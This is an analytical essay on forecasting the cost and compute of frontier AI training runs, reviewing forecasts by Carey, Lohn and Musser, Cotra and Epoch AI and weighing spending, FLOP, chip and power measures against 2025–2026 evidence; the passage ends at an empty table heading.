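OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year. Carey compared this with the price of computing, which had fallen tenfold every 4 years over the long run but more recently only every 12 years. Falling prices could offset only a small part of the growth in compute, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

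The calculation also needed a starting cost and a ceiling. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost roughly $10 million, including the experiments behind it. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that. The ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the country had spent on the Manhattan Project. For a private company, the ceiling was $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google.

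At that growth rate, $10 million becomes $20 billion in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and $200 billion in 5 to 6 years. If specialised chips made computing another thousand times cheaper, the trend could last three or four years longer. Carey therefore estimated that the trend would last between 3.5 and 10 years, ending between early 2022 and mid-2028.

Carey's footnotes contain a small error. Doubling every 3.5 months means growing tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, but the calculation uses 0.97 orders of magnitude a year. With the right figure, the $200 billion experiment would come after 4.5 to 5.5 years. The conclusion still holds because growth is so fast that even a tenfold error in the starting cost or the ceiling would move the date by little more than a year.

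Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 with the rental price of Google's TPUs. With the TPUs running at full speed, a petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP) cost about $450. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. That run would have been slightly smaller than the example run of 10^26 FLOP. They then calculated when staying on the trend would cost as much as some famous projects, and eventually as much as the whole US economy.

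| One training run would cost as much as | Date |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP, if computing prices stayed constant | June 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubled every four years | November 2026 |
| US GDP, if compute per dollar doubled every two years | May 2027 |

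Lohn and Musser's figure for Apollo, 2.2% of GDP a year, looks too high. Carey's figures for 1966, NASA's peak year, give about 0.55%. Using the lower figure would bring that date forward by only about seven months.

Lohn and Musser also checked whether enough chips would exist. They generously estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, training a single model by the end of 2025 would require all of those chips for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay that limit until December 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

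They and Carey were right that OpenAI's trend couldn't last. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero to July 2025, a training run would then have used about 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train, which is 0.002% of US GDP in 2021.

### When it broke

The trend ended long before anyone reached those budget limits. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) compared the largest runs before and after OpenAI published its analysis. The largest run's compute doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. Staying on the trend would have required about 100 times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

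This finding depended partly on one uncertain estimate. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, at 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. That calculation assumed DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each. The 2021 post used the figures from DeepMind's later paper, 12 agents and 44 days, and got 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A commenter then pointed out that the new calculation had confused chips with boards, and lowered the figure to 6 × 10^22.

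Lohn and Musser's own numbers suggest that GPT-3 was already about eight months behind the trend, which they described as more or less uninterrupted up to that model. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, whereas the trend implied 20,000.

Money can't have been the binding limit, because GPT-3 cost about $2 million, a ten-thousandth of Carey's private ceiling. As Carey made clear, a spending ceiling gives the latest date a trend can end. Developers can stop much earlier if they don't expect a larger run to be worth the price. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years. Carey called this bold because he thought private companies would run out of money before then, but they fell behind the trend almost at once.

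OpenAI's trend may also have been too steep from the start. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that later analysis with more data found a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero was an extreme outlier at the end of OpenAI's series, which made earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower.

The same trend led to opposite forecasts. Brockman used it to argue that artificial general intelligence could be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, argued that it was more naturally a reason for pessimism. Suppose a test score rose by 60 points over six years. If compute grew tenfold in that time, a tenfold increase added 60 points, but if it grew 300,000-fold, each tenfold increase added only 11. People who had underestimated the growth in compute had therefore overestimated how much each increase in compute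 achieves and how long progress could continue at the same pace.

Garfinkel pointed out that people usually see rapidly rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend more and more to discover new drugs at the same rate. He expected AI progress to slow fairly soon and be disappointing unless something major changed. The data also covered only the best-funded projects, so they were a poor guide to how much computing a typical researcher had.

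Garfinkel's reasoning about past returns was sound, but progress didn't disappoint. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), progress since 2020 has come from compute, and AI systems have gone from doing tasks that take people seconds to doing tasks that take them hours. Growth in compute slowed to a still very fast four- or fivefold a year. Developers could sustain that rate for years because the largest runs of 2018 to 2020 had cost so little.

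Garfinkel allowed that the trend would be good news in one case, if some known amount of compute were nearly enough for human-level AI. Carey had tried to estimate such amounts. At the median of the estimates Carey used, simulating a human brain for 18 years would take about 7 million petaFLOPS-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's trend would have passed that level by early 2022. Grok 4 came close to it in 2025, three and a half years later than the trend implied, and its training cost a fortieth of the $20 billion that Carey had taken as the limit on private spending.

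### How much developers would spend

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used quantities such as the computation a human brain performs to estimate the compute required to train a transformative AI, one that would profoundly change the economy. To predict when someone could afford that much compute, Cotra also had to forecast training budgets, the price of computing and algorithmic progress.

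According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, the most expensive published training run when Cotra wrote was AlphaStar, at roughly $1 million. Hadshar reports that Cotra expected that figure to rise to $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021, $1 billion by 2025 and $100 billion by 2040. Spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP and then grow with that economy, at about 3% a year.

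Cotra based the figure for 2040 on company finances. The leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, were worth close to $1 trillion each and could probably borrow up to half their value. She concluded that one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI project. She assumed the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that computing.

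Hadshar compares Cotra's path with forecasts from a 2022 tournament, in which about 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted the cost of the largest AI experiment. Their median forecast was $35 million by the end of 2024, and their forecasts implied that the cost would double only every 8.4 years after that.

| Forecast | Predicted cost of the largest run | Best current estimate |
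|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | $20 million by end of 2020 | $2 million (GPT-3) |
| Cotra, 2020 | $80 million by end of 2021 | $2 million to $3 million (Megatron-Turing NLG) |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion by 2025 | $500 million (Grok 4, July 2025) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million by end of 2024 | $50 million (Llama 3.1 405B), or $390 million if GPT-4.5 counts |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | about $300 million by 2050 (implied) | $500 million in 2025 |
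| Cottier, 2023 | $380 million at start of 2025 | $390 million (GPT-4.5, February 2025) |

The first figures in Cotra's forecast were at least ten times the cost of any publicly known model from that time. She expected the most expensive training runs to be for unreleased models, so published models can't fully test the forecast. By 2025 spending had largely caught up, and her forecast was only twice the estimated cost of Grok 4. Her conservative alternative of $300 million was too low, by a slightly smaller factor. In 2022, after technology shares fell sharply, she had said that a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely than she first thought.

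The superforecasters did much worse. OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months after the tournament, and its cost of about $40 million already exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 probably counts too, because the question covered unreleased models and Epoch AI includes that training run in OpenAI's 2024 spending. Many forecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and some argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. Cotra had instead asked how much companies could afford to spend if AI kept improving.

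With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model puts the median date for transformative AI at about 2090 instead of 2050. Hadshar found that the growth rate of spending was the largest single cause of the gap.

### Errors in price and efficiency

Converting a spending forecast into a compute forecast requires an assumption about how much compute a dollar will buy. In 2020, Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP and that this would double every 2.5 years, reaching 4 × 10^17 by 2025. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) raised the starting figure almost tenfold because newer chips were better, large companies paid less and utilisation had improved. Hadshar gives the revised forecast for 2025 as 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

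Grok 4's estimated compute and cost imply about 10^18 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's original figure of 4 × 10^17 was 2.5 times too low, and her revised figure of 3.8 × 10^18 was 3.8 times too high. At the original figure, her $1 billion budget buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26, because she overestimated both the budget and the price of computing, and the two errors nearly cancelled. At the revised figure, the same budget buys 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, more than seven times Grok 4's estimated compute.

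Lohn and Musser also overestimated the future price of computing. They estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days (3.9 × 10^25 FLOP) and cost about $200 million. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with almost exactly that much compute for about $50 million.

Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computing but far off on algorithmic progress, which was her largest error. She put it at about 30% a year, while a more recent estimate is 200%, or threefold growth. Developers' effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 3.6-fold a year in her model, compared with 10.7-fold using the newer figures. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

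Tom Davidson's updated version of Cotra's model had given a median date of 2043. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into it, the median moved to 2030. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model, and had described her spending forecast as a simple trendline that she hadn't thought about much.

### How the choice of models changed the growth rate

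Cottier's 2023 study for Epoch AI reported that training cost grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (about threefold) across all systems, but by only 0.2 (about 1.6-fold) among large-scale systems, which used unusually high compute for their date. The 0.49 figure combines two methods of pricing the hardware, one of which gave 0.51 for the full sample of 124 systems.

The last column of the table starts from the estimated $3.27 million cost of Minerva (June 2022), the most expensive system in the data, and applies each growth rate for three years.

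| Sample | Systems | Growth, orders of magnitude a year | Yearly multiple | Implied cost in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 | 3.2 | $111 million |
| September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 | 2.8 | $68 million |
| October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 | 3.8 | $180 million |
| Large-scale systems, 2015 to 2022 | 25 | 0.2 | 1.6 | $13 million |
| Top ten in compute at release (2024 study) | 41 | 0.38 | 2.4 | $45 million |

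Much of the variation comes from DeepMind's Go-playing systems. AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $1.5 million in 2017, about 5,000 times the average trend at the time, and no system in the data cost more until about four years later. Starting the sample after the last Go system raises the growth rate from 0.44 to 0.58, although this also removes other models from those years. Among the large-scale systems, the early outliers have even more influence, because there are only 25 data points and the trend line starts so high.

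The slow and fast growth rates couldn't both have lasted. Extending them to 2030 puts an average system at $500 million and a large one at $80 million, which is impossible if large systems remain the most expensive. Cottier acknowledged this but still took the slower trend as evidence that growth in the largest budgets would be slower in the long run.

So far, the forecasts that used faster growth rates have been more accurate. Cost grew about threefold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, close to the rate for all systems. Yet every figure in the last column is far below Grok 4's $500 million, because the starting cost was also too low. Cottier suspected that it was. His method gave $3.2 million for PaLM, the Google model from which Minerva was built, while other estimates ran from $9 million to $23 million. His overall best guess was that true costs were about four times what his method gave.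 Starting from four times Minerva's estimated cost and growing at 0.49 orders of magnitude a year gives $386 million by mid-2025.

Cottier forecast that the most expensive training run at the start of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. The midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 is $390 million, but that estimate is very uncertain, so the close match is partly luck. The forecast was still well founded. The superforecasters' median for a date one day earlier was less than a tenth as large.

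For the years after 2025, Cottier relied more on judgement. He blended the results for all systems and large ones, which gave growth of 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. He lowered this to 0.3, partly because he doubted that anyone would spend $200 billion on a training run by 2035, and then to 0.2 in deference to Cotra. A year later, Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 0.38, almost the same as his starting figure. Because he borrowed from Cotra, the similarity of their long-run forecasts is weak evidence that either is right.

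Cottier then estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extrapolating from Minerva's cost gave 2032 if costs grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, and 2047 if they grew by 0.2. His best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. It assumed the slower growth rate but a higher starting cost of $380 million in 2025.

If the same calculation starts from Grok 4, training cost reaches $233 billion around the end of 2038 with growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (about 1.6 times), in 2032 with growth of 2.4 times, and in 2030 with Epoch AI's latest rate of 3.5 times. Raising the $233 billion ceiling tenfold adds about two years at the fastest of these rates and five at the slowest.

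Like Carey's limit, these are dates by which growth must slow, and other constraints could slow it sooner. Using a one-gigawatt data centre for 100 days costs about $2.3 billion, so a $233 billion training run of that length would need around 100 gigawatts at today's costs. That is about 90 times the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site.

### The billion-dollar run

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. GPT-4 cost about $40 million in March 2023, and if costs grew 2.4 times a year from there, the largest runs would reach $1 billion in late 2026.

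The deadline is now weeks away, and no publicly known training run has cost $1 billion. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4's $500 million in July 2025, they would have reached $1 billion in spring 2026. At 3.5 times a year, they would have reached it early in 2026. At Cotra's rate of doubling every two years, they would reach it in July 2027.

The projection has probably come true, though no one outside the companies can confirm it. Final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024. The same share of the roughly $50 billion it has committed for 2026 would be $3.5 billion. That would pay for at least one run above $1 billion unless OpenAI divided it fairly evenly among four or more models. OpenAI might also have had no run that large if it put nearly all the extra money into experiments, as it may have done with GPT-5.

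Even a confirmed billion-dollar run might cost that much partly because of higher prices. Repeating Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours at October's rental price of $2.74 per hour would cost $674 million instead of about $490 million.

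## When spending is the better indicator, and when the operation count is

A forecaster estimating the size of training runs in 2028 can extend the trend in spending or the trend in FLOP. The two lead to the same forecast only if the price of computing keeps changing as it did in the past. When it doesn't, the better series depends on the question and on whether money or chip supply limits developers.

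### The case for spending

Growth in training compute has to slow eventually, and forecasters can estimate the limit that developers' funds place on it. A FLOP count alone doesn't show whether a developer can afford a run, but forecasters can compare the run's cost in dollars with the developer's revenue, cash and credit. At the example's price, a run of 10^28 FLOP costs $14 billion.

Such ceilings have a poor record, though. Carey's limits were too high to predict when OpenAI's early trend would break. A ceiling can also be too low, because investors lend against income a company doesn't have yet. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind those plans. A ceiling of one year's revenue would have been too low by a factor of more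 than five.

Spending decisions also come before the computation they pay for. Outsiders usually learn a model's FLOP count after its release, if at all, while the contracts for its chips may have been signed a year or two earlier. For example, the debt that pays for Anthropic's TPUs becomes available in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, with about $24 billion expected by summer 2027. Outsiders can use those terms to roughly estimate the delivery schedule in advance.

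But some orders never turn into computing. During the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and manufacturers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with excess capacity and heavy losses. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) gives this as one reason chipmakers have been slow to believe that AI companies' demand is real. Deliveries can also be late. Microsoft cut its expected capital expenditure for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were behind schedule, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

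A total budget also includes work that isn't counted in the FLOP of a single training run. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and GPT-5 probably required more development work than GPT-4.5 even though its final run used less compute. A forecaster who followed only the FLOP of OpenAI's flagship models would have concluded in 2025 that the company's effort was shrinking.

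However, total spending can include more than research. OpenAI's computing bill rose 2.4-fold, from $6.8 billion in 2024 to a reported $16 billion in 2025, but its R&D compute spending rose only about 1.8-fold, from $5 billion to $9 billion. The rest of the growth came from serving customers. Total spending is therefore a good measure of research effort only if the split between research and serving customers is known or fairly stable, and at OpenAI it changed a lot in one year.

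The last argument for spending is that audited accounts are harder to misstate than an undisclosed FLOP count. US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in a registration statement, whereas a developer that publishes no FLOP figure can't be caught misreporting one. Anthropic's filing gave its computing expense to the nearest million dollars, while outside estimates of a model's FLOP are often uncertain by a factor of three or more. But the filing's precise figures don't include the cost of any single model, and those for the third quarter were unaudited. A legitimate change in the assumed life of chips can also halve an owner's yearly expense for them. Accounts are therefore best for checking estimates of a company's whole effort, and outsiders can learn little from them about one training run.

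### The case for the operation count

The main reason to forecast with FLOP is that researchers have measured how a model's performance depends on it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of its training compute, provided its size and training data grow in the right proportion. They found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%. Such relationships are called scaling laws. They don't include dollars because a model learns the same amount from a given computation whatever the developer paid for it.

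Scaling laws have limits as forecasting tools. They predict how well a model guesses the next token, which is only loosely related to whether it can fix a software bug. Each law also describes one family of designs and training data. Algorithmic progress changes the performance that a given amount of compute produces, and reinforcement learning adds capabilities that the original laws didn't cover. A forecast based on FLOP therefore needs a correction for efficiency, which is very uncertain.

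FLOP counts also stay the same when prices change, and they are comparable between buyers. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25. But Llama's estimated amortised cost was higher, at $50 million compared with $30 million for Gemini. Most of the difference comes from Google's cheap TPUs, and there is no reason to expect that they made Gemini less capable. The advantage of FLOP counts is smaller in practice, because the uncertainty in outsiders' estimates can be as large as the price differences they are meant to avoid.

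One could compare the two measures directly by using FLOP to predict the test scores of models released at about the same time, then checking whether adding cost improves the prediction. The cost of the final training run probably wouldn't improve it, because discounts and chip ownership change that cost without affecting what the model learns. Development cost might, because it includes experiments, data and staff that improve a model without adding to its FLOP. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are consistent with this, but they are only one pair of models.

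Finally, the physical limits on AI apply to quantities, such as the number of silicon wafers a chip factory can process in a month or the megawatts a grid connection can carry. If every developer doubles its budget while the supply of chips grows by half, prices rise and computing grows by only half. CNAS reports that long-term contracts can tie up so much wafer and memory production that more isn't available at any price.

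Over time, money does loosen these limits. AI companies first got more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for factory capacity, and high prices are now paying for new factories. According to CNAS, an advanced factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. It is therefore safer to base a forecast for the next one or two years on physical quantities, while a five-year forecast has to allow for the capacity that higher spending can add.

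### Forecasting with both

Forecasters usually combine the two measures. They project spending, convert it into compute, and then adjust for better algorithms:

compute = spending × operations per dollar

effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) relates growth in spending to growth in training compute. It measures spending by the acquisition cost of the cluster behind the largest training run, which had been growing about threefold a year. Chip speed was growing about 1.4-fold a year and chip prices by up to 20%, so computing speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. The paper projects that the largest runs, starting at 100 days, will lengthen by 13% a year. Multiplying 3 by 1.3 and 1.13 gives 4.4, close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI assumes until 2030.

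Under this method, a $3.5 billion cluster replaces the example's $1.17 billion cluster a year later. The new cluster also gets 30% more speed per dollar and runs for 113 days instead of 100, so it performs 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26.

Epoch AI then estimates how many other models will come close to the largest. It takes the historical distribution of compute among notable models, adjusts it for the expected number of models within a factor of ten of the largest, and draws random samples from it. The three scenarios differ in spending, the number of models near the frontier, and the total number of notable models.

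| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

The cost of the largest cluster varies 33-fold across the scenarios, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP varies less than ninefold. That threshold will be far below the frontier by 2030, so the count depends mainly on how many ordinary models developers release. Spending matters much more for the largest models. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027 in the aggressive scenario and in 2029 in the conservative one.

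Epoch AI also checked its spending forecast against the electricity it would require. Its first median scenario had a $300 billion cluster in 2030, but the power needed for all the projected models looked too high, so Epoch AI lowered the figure to $200 billion. Even then, training would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of what Epoch AI expected all the world's AI data centres to have.

Epoch AI considers compute but not algorithmic progress. Tom Davidson's compute-centred model, the updated version of Cotra's, includes both. Davidson multiplies spending, hardware price-performance and software efficiency to get effective compute. In the model, as AI becomes more capable, it automates part of the research on hardware and software, which speeds up progress in both, and investors respond by spending more.

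The table below applies the combined method to the example run, with spending tripling each year for two years. The last row assumes that algorithmic efficiency also triples each year.

| | Today | After two years, cost per FLOP falls 30% a year | After two years, cost per FLOP rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $140 million | $1.26 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Cost per FLOP, relative to today | 1 | 0.49 | 1.44 |
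| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Effective compute, in today's FLOP | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 5.6 × 10^27 |

The same budget buys about 18 times as much compute in one case and 6 times as much in the other. Both price assumptions are realistic, since a 30% yearly fall is close to the long-run trend for chips, while the price of one-year H100 contracts rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026.

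Algorithmic progress adds more uncertainty than the price of computing. Over two years, algorithmic efficiency would grow 2.5-fold at the lowest rate in the evidence, 1.57-fold a year, and 100-fold at a rate of tenfold a year. That is a 40-fold range, compared with a threefold range from the price of computing. Better data on spending would therefore improve a forecast of FLOP more than a forecast of capability.

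Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't model how they affect one another. In a shortage, rapid growth in spending drives up the price of computing, so a forecaster who combines a spending boom with the usual fall in that price will predict too much compute. Using current rental prices for the first year or two, then returning gradually to the long-run trend, would reduce this error.

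### Whether money or chips set the limit in 2026

Spending is the better indicator when developers can't get enough money, because their budgets then determine how fast computing grows. If they have the money but can't get enough chips, a larger budget mostly raises prices, so chip production is the better indicator.

In August 2026, the financing available to Anthropic gave good reason to think that money was not limiting it. Investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the hardware, leases it to Anthropic for five years and repays the debt from the lease payments. Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, agreed to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion. Five data-centre projects with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity raised another $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google.

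Most of the Broadcom-backed debt carries 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support carries 8.5%, partly because its lenders are last in line for repayment. At 8.5%, the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75% would have cost an extra $660 million in interest in the first year, less than a tenth of the roughly $8 billion a year needed to repay the whole $34.5 billion over five years. Higher interest rates would therefore have raised Anthropic's costs only modestly, and would have mattered much less than a refusal to lend.

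Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reports that by November some banks were reluctant to finance more AI deals, even with guarantees from the largest technology companies. This directly challenges Epoch AI's argument, which depends on such guarantees keeping lenders willing. Parekh puts worldwide AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September, but two months are weak evidence of a trend when a single deal can exceed $30 billion. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, citing The Information, reports that all four high-yield data-centre bond sales since July were at a discount, compared with three of ten in the previous twelve months, but that no major deal had been withdrawn.

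The largest technology companies are also running short of their own cash. Epoch AI projected in June that the free cash flow of five of them, meaning the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, would reach zero in the third quarter of 2026. The projection extrapolated growth of about 70% a year in capital expenditure and about 23% in cash from operations.

| | When Epoch AI's trends implied negative free cash flow | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
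|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The cash-flow figures come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the quarter's results. The four companies together spent about $26 billion more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's trends implied that free cash flow at Oracle, the fifth company, would turn negative even earlier. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative sooner than their trends implied. For Alphabet, a $5.2 billion European Union fine and a larger stock of TPUs explain part of the difference.

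When free cash flow is negative, these companies have to fund further growth from savings, loans or new shares. They can still be profitable, because most of the cost of a data centre reduces profits only over later years. The ratings agency S&P expects free cash flow at the six largest builders to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

Chips have been scarce throughout. CNAS concluded in May that the tightest limit on AI computing was now chip production rather than electricity, which had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, had been running its production lines for them at or above planned capacity since late 2025. Analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million because of a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors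 to memory.

This shortage stems from 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less than in 2022 even as demand for AI chips took off. Because new factories take years to build, chipmakers' capital expenditure is a better early indicator of how much computing the world will have than AI developers' budgets are.

Rental prices are the most useful evidence on whether money or chips run short first. If money did, buyers would drop out and chips would become cheaper to rent. In mid-October 2026, after debt issuance had fallen, completed H100 rentals still averaged $2.74 an hour, compared with $1.70 for one-year contracts a year earlier. The two prices aren't quite comparable, but the gap is large. Microsoft's lower capital expenditure also came from late deliveries rather than a lack of funds.

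Chip supply therefore still seems to be the tighter limit at the end of 2026, although financing is closer to becoming one than it was in August. If H100 rents fell while TSMC's factories stayed full, that would be a sign that this had changed. Until then, growth in chip shipments is the better guide to total computing, and spending is more useful for predicting which companies will get the chips.

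### How much room the frontier labs have

A developer can grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. The table compares that total with Epoch AI's later estimates for five developers. These estimates cover research, training and serving customers.

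| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38% of the total, which is 16 million if chips start work three months after their sale. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been operating, and the five would have had about half. Much of the rest serves other AI developers, image and video generators, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements.

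OpenAI's computing power grew fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's computing power and grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. World growth may already be slower. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold chips at 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at that rate, the two companies would reach 80% in about three years.

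They are unlikely to get that far at the same pace, because their competitors also want chips. As their share of the world's computing grows, their own computing can grow only about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

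For the next two or three years, a lab's own contracts should predict its compute better than world chip production does. After that, chip production will matter more for the leading labs too, and extrapolating their recent spending growth would probably give forecasts that are much too high.

### Chip-hours, H100-equivalents and megawatts

Several other measures fall between dollars and FLOP. They count equipment or its use, so they avoid some of the problems with prices and can be easier to observe than operations.

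Chip-hours are the simplest measure, but they are comparable only between runs on the same kind of chip. The example run takes 70.2 million chip-hours on H100s and about 30 million on Google's Ironwood.

H100-equivalents account for differences in chip speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Counting only chips would have understated the growth in computing power by about a third.

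H100-equivalents measure how much computing capacity a developer has, not how much it uses for training. With 1.74 million of them, OpenAI could do the example run about 217 times a year at 40% utilisation if it did nothing else. But it divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and customers in 2025, and final runs were probably a small part of the R&D share. Capacity sets an upper limit on a developer's largest run, but OpenAI's runs have been far below that limit.

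The conversion to H100-equivalents uses peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how many customers a chip can serve. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each read for all of them. In a simple version of the calculation in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), with requests of 8,000 tokens, a rack of 72 GB200 chips needs about 870 simultaneous users before arithmetic becomes the limit. A GB300 rack is 50% faster at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at reading memory.

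The length of each request matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long tasks by AI agents. The number of H100-equivalents is the same for both. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. This gap between computing power and token output is becoming a problem for measuring training too, because reinforcement learning requires models to generate large amounts of text.

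Power capacity in megawatts is often the easiest measure to observe, because data centres need grid connections and permits before they open. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity for three consecutive years, and Epoch AI used those figures to estimate its compute.

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 0.5 million |
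| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 0.6 million |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million | 0.9 million |

Power capacity grew about threefold a year and computing about fourfold, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Forecasting computing from planned megawatts therefore requires an assumption about the efficiency of future chips, just as forecasting it from dollars requires an assumption about price. The last column also depends on Epoch AI's assumptions about which chips OpenAI used. As a rough check, OpenAI's reported $16 billion of computing spending in 2025 would pay for about 910,000 H100s for a year at $2 per H100-hour. That number is between the estimates for the start and end of 2025.

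### Matching the measure to the question

| Forecasting question | Most useful measure | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
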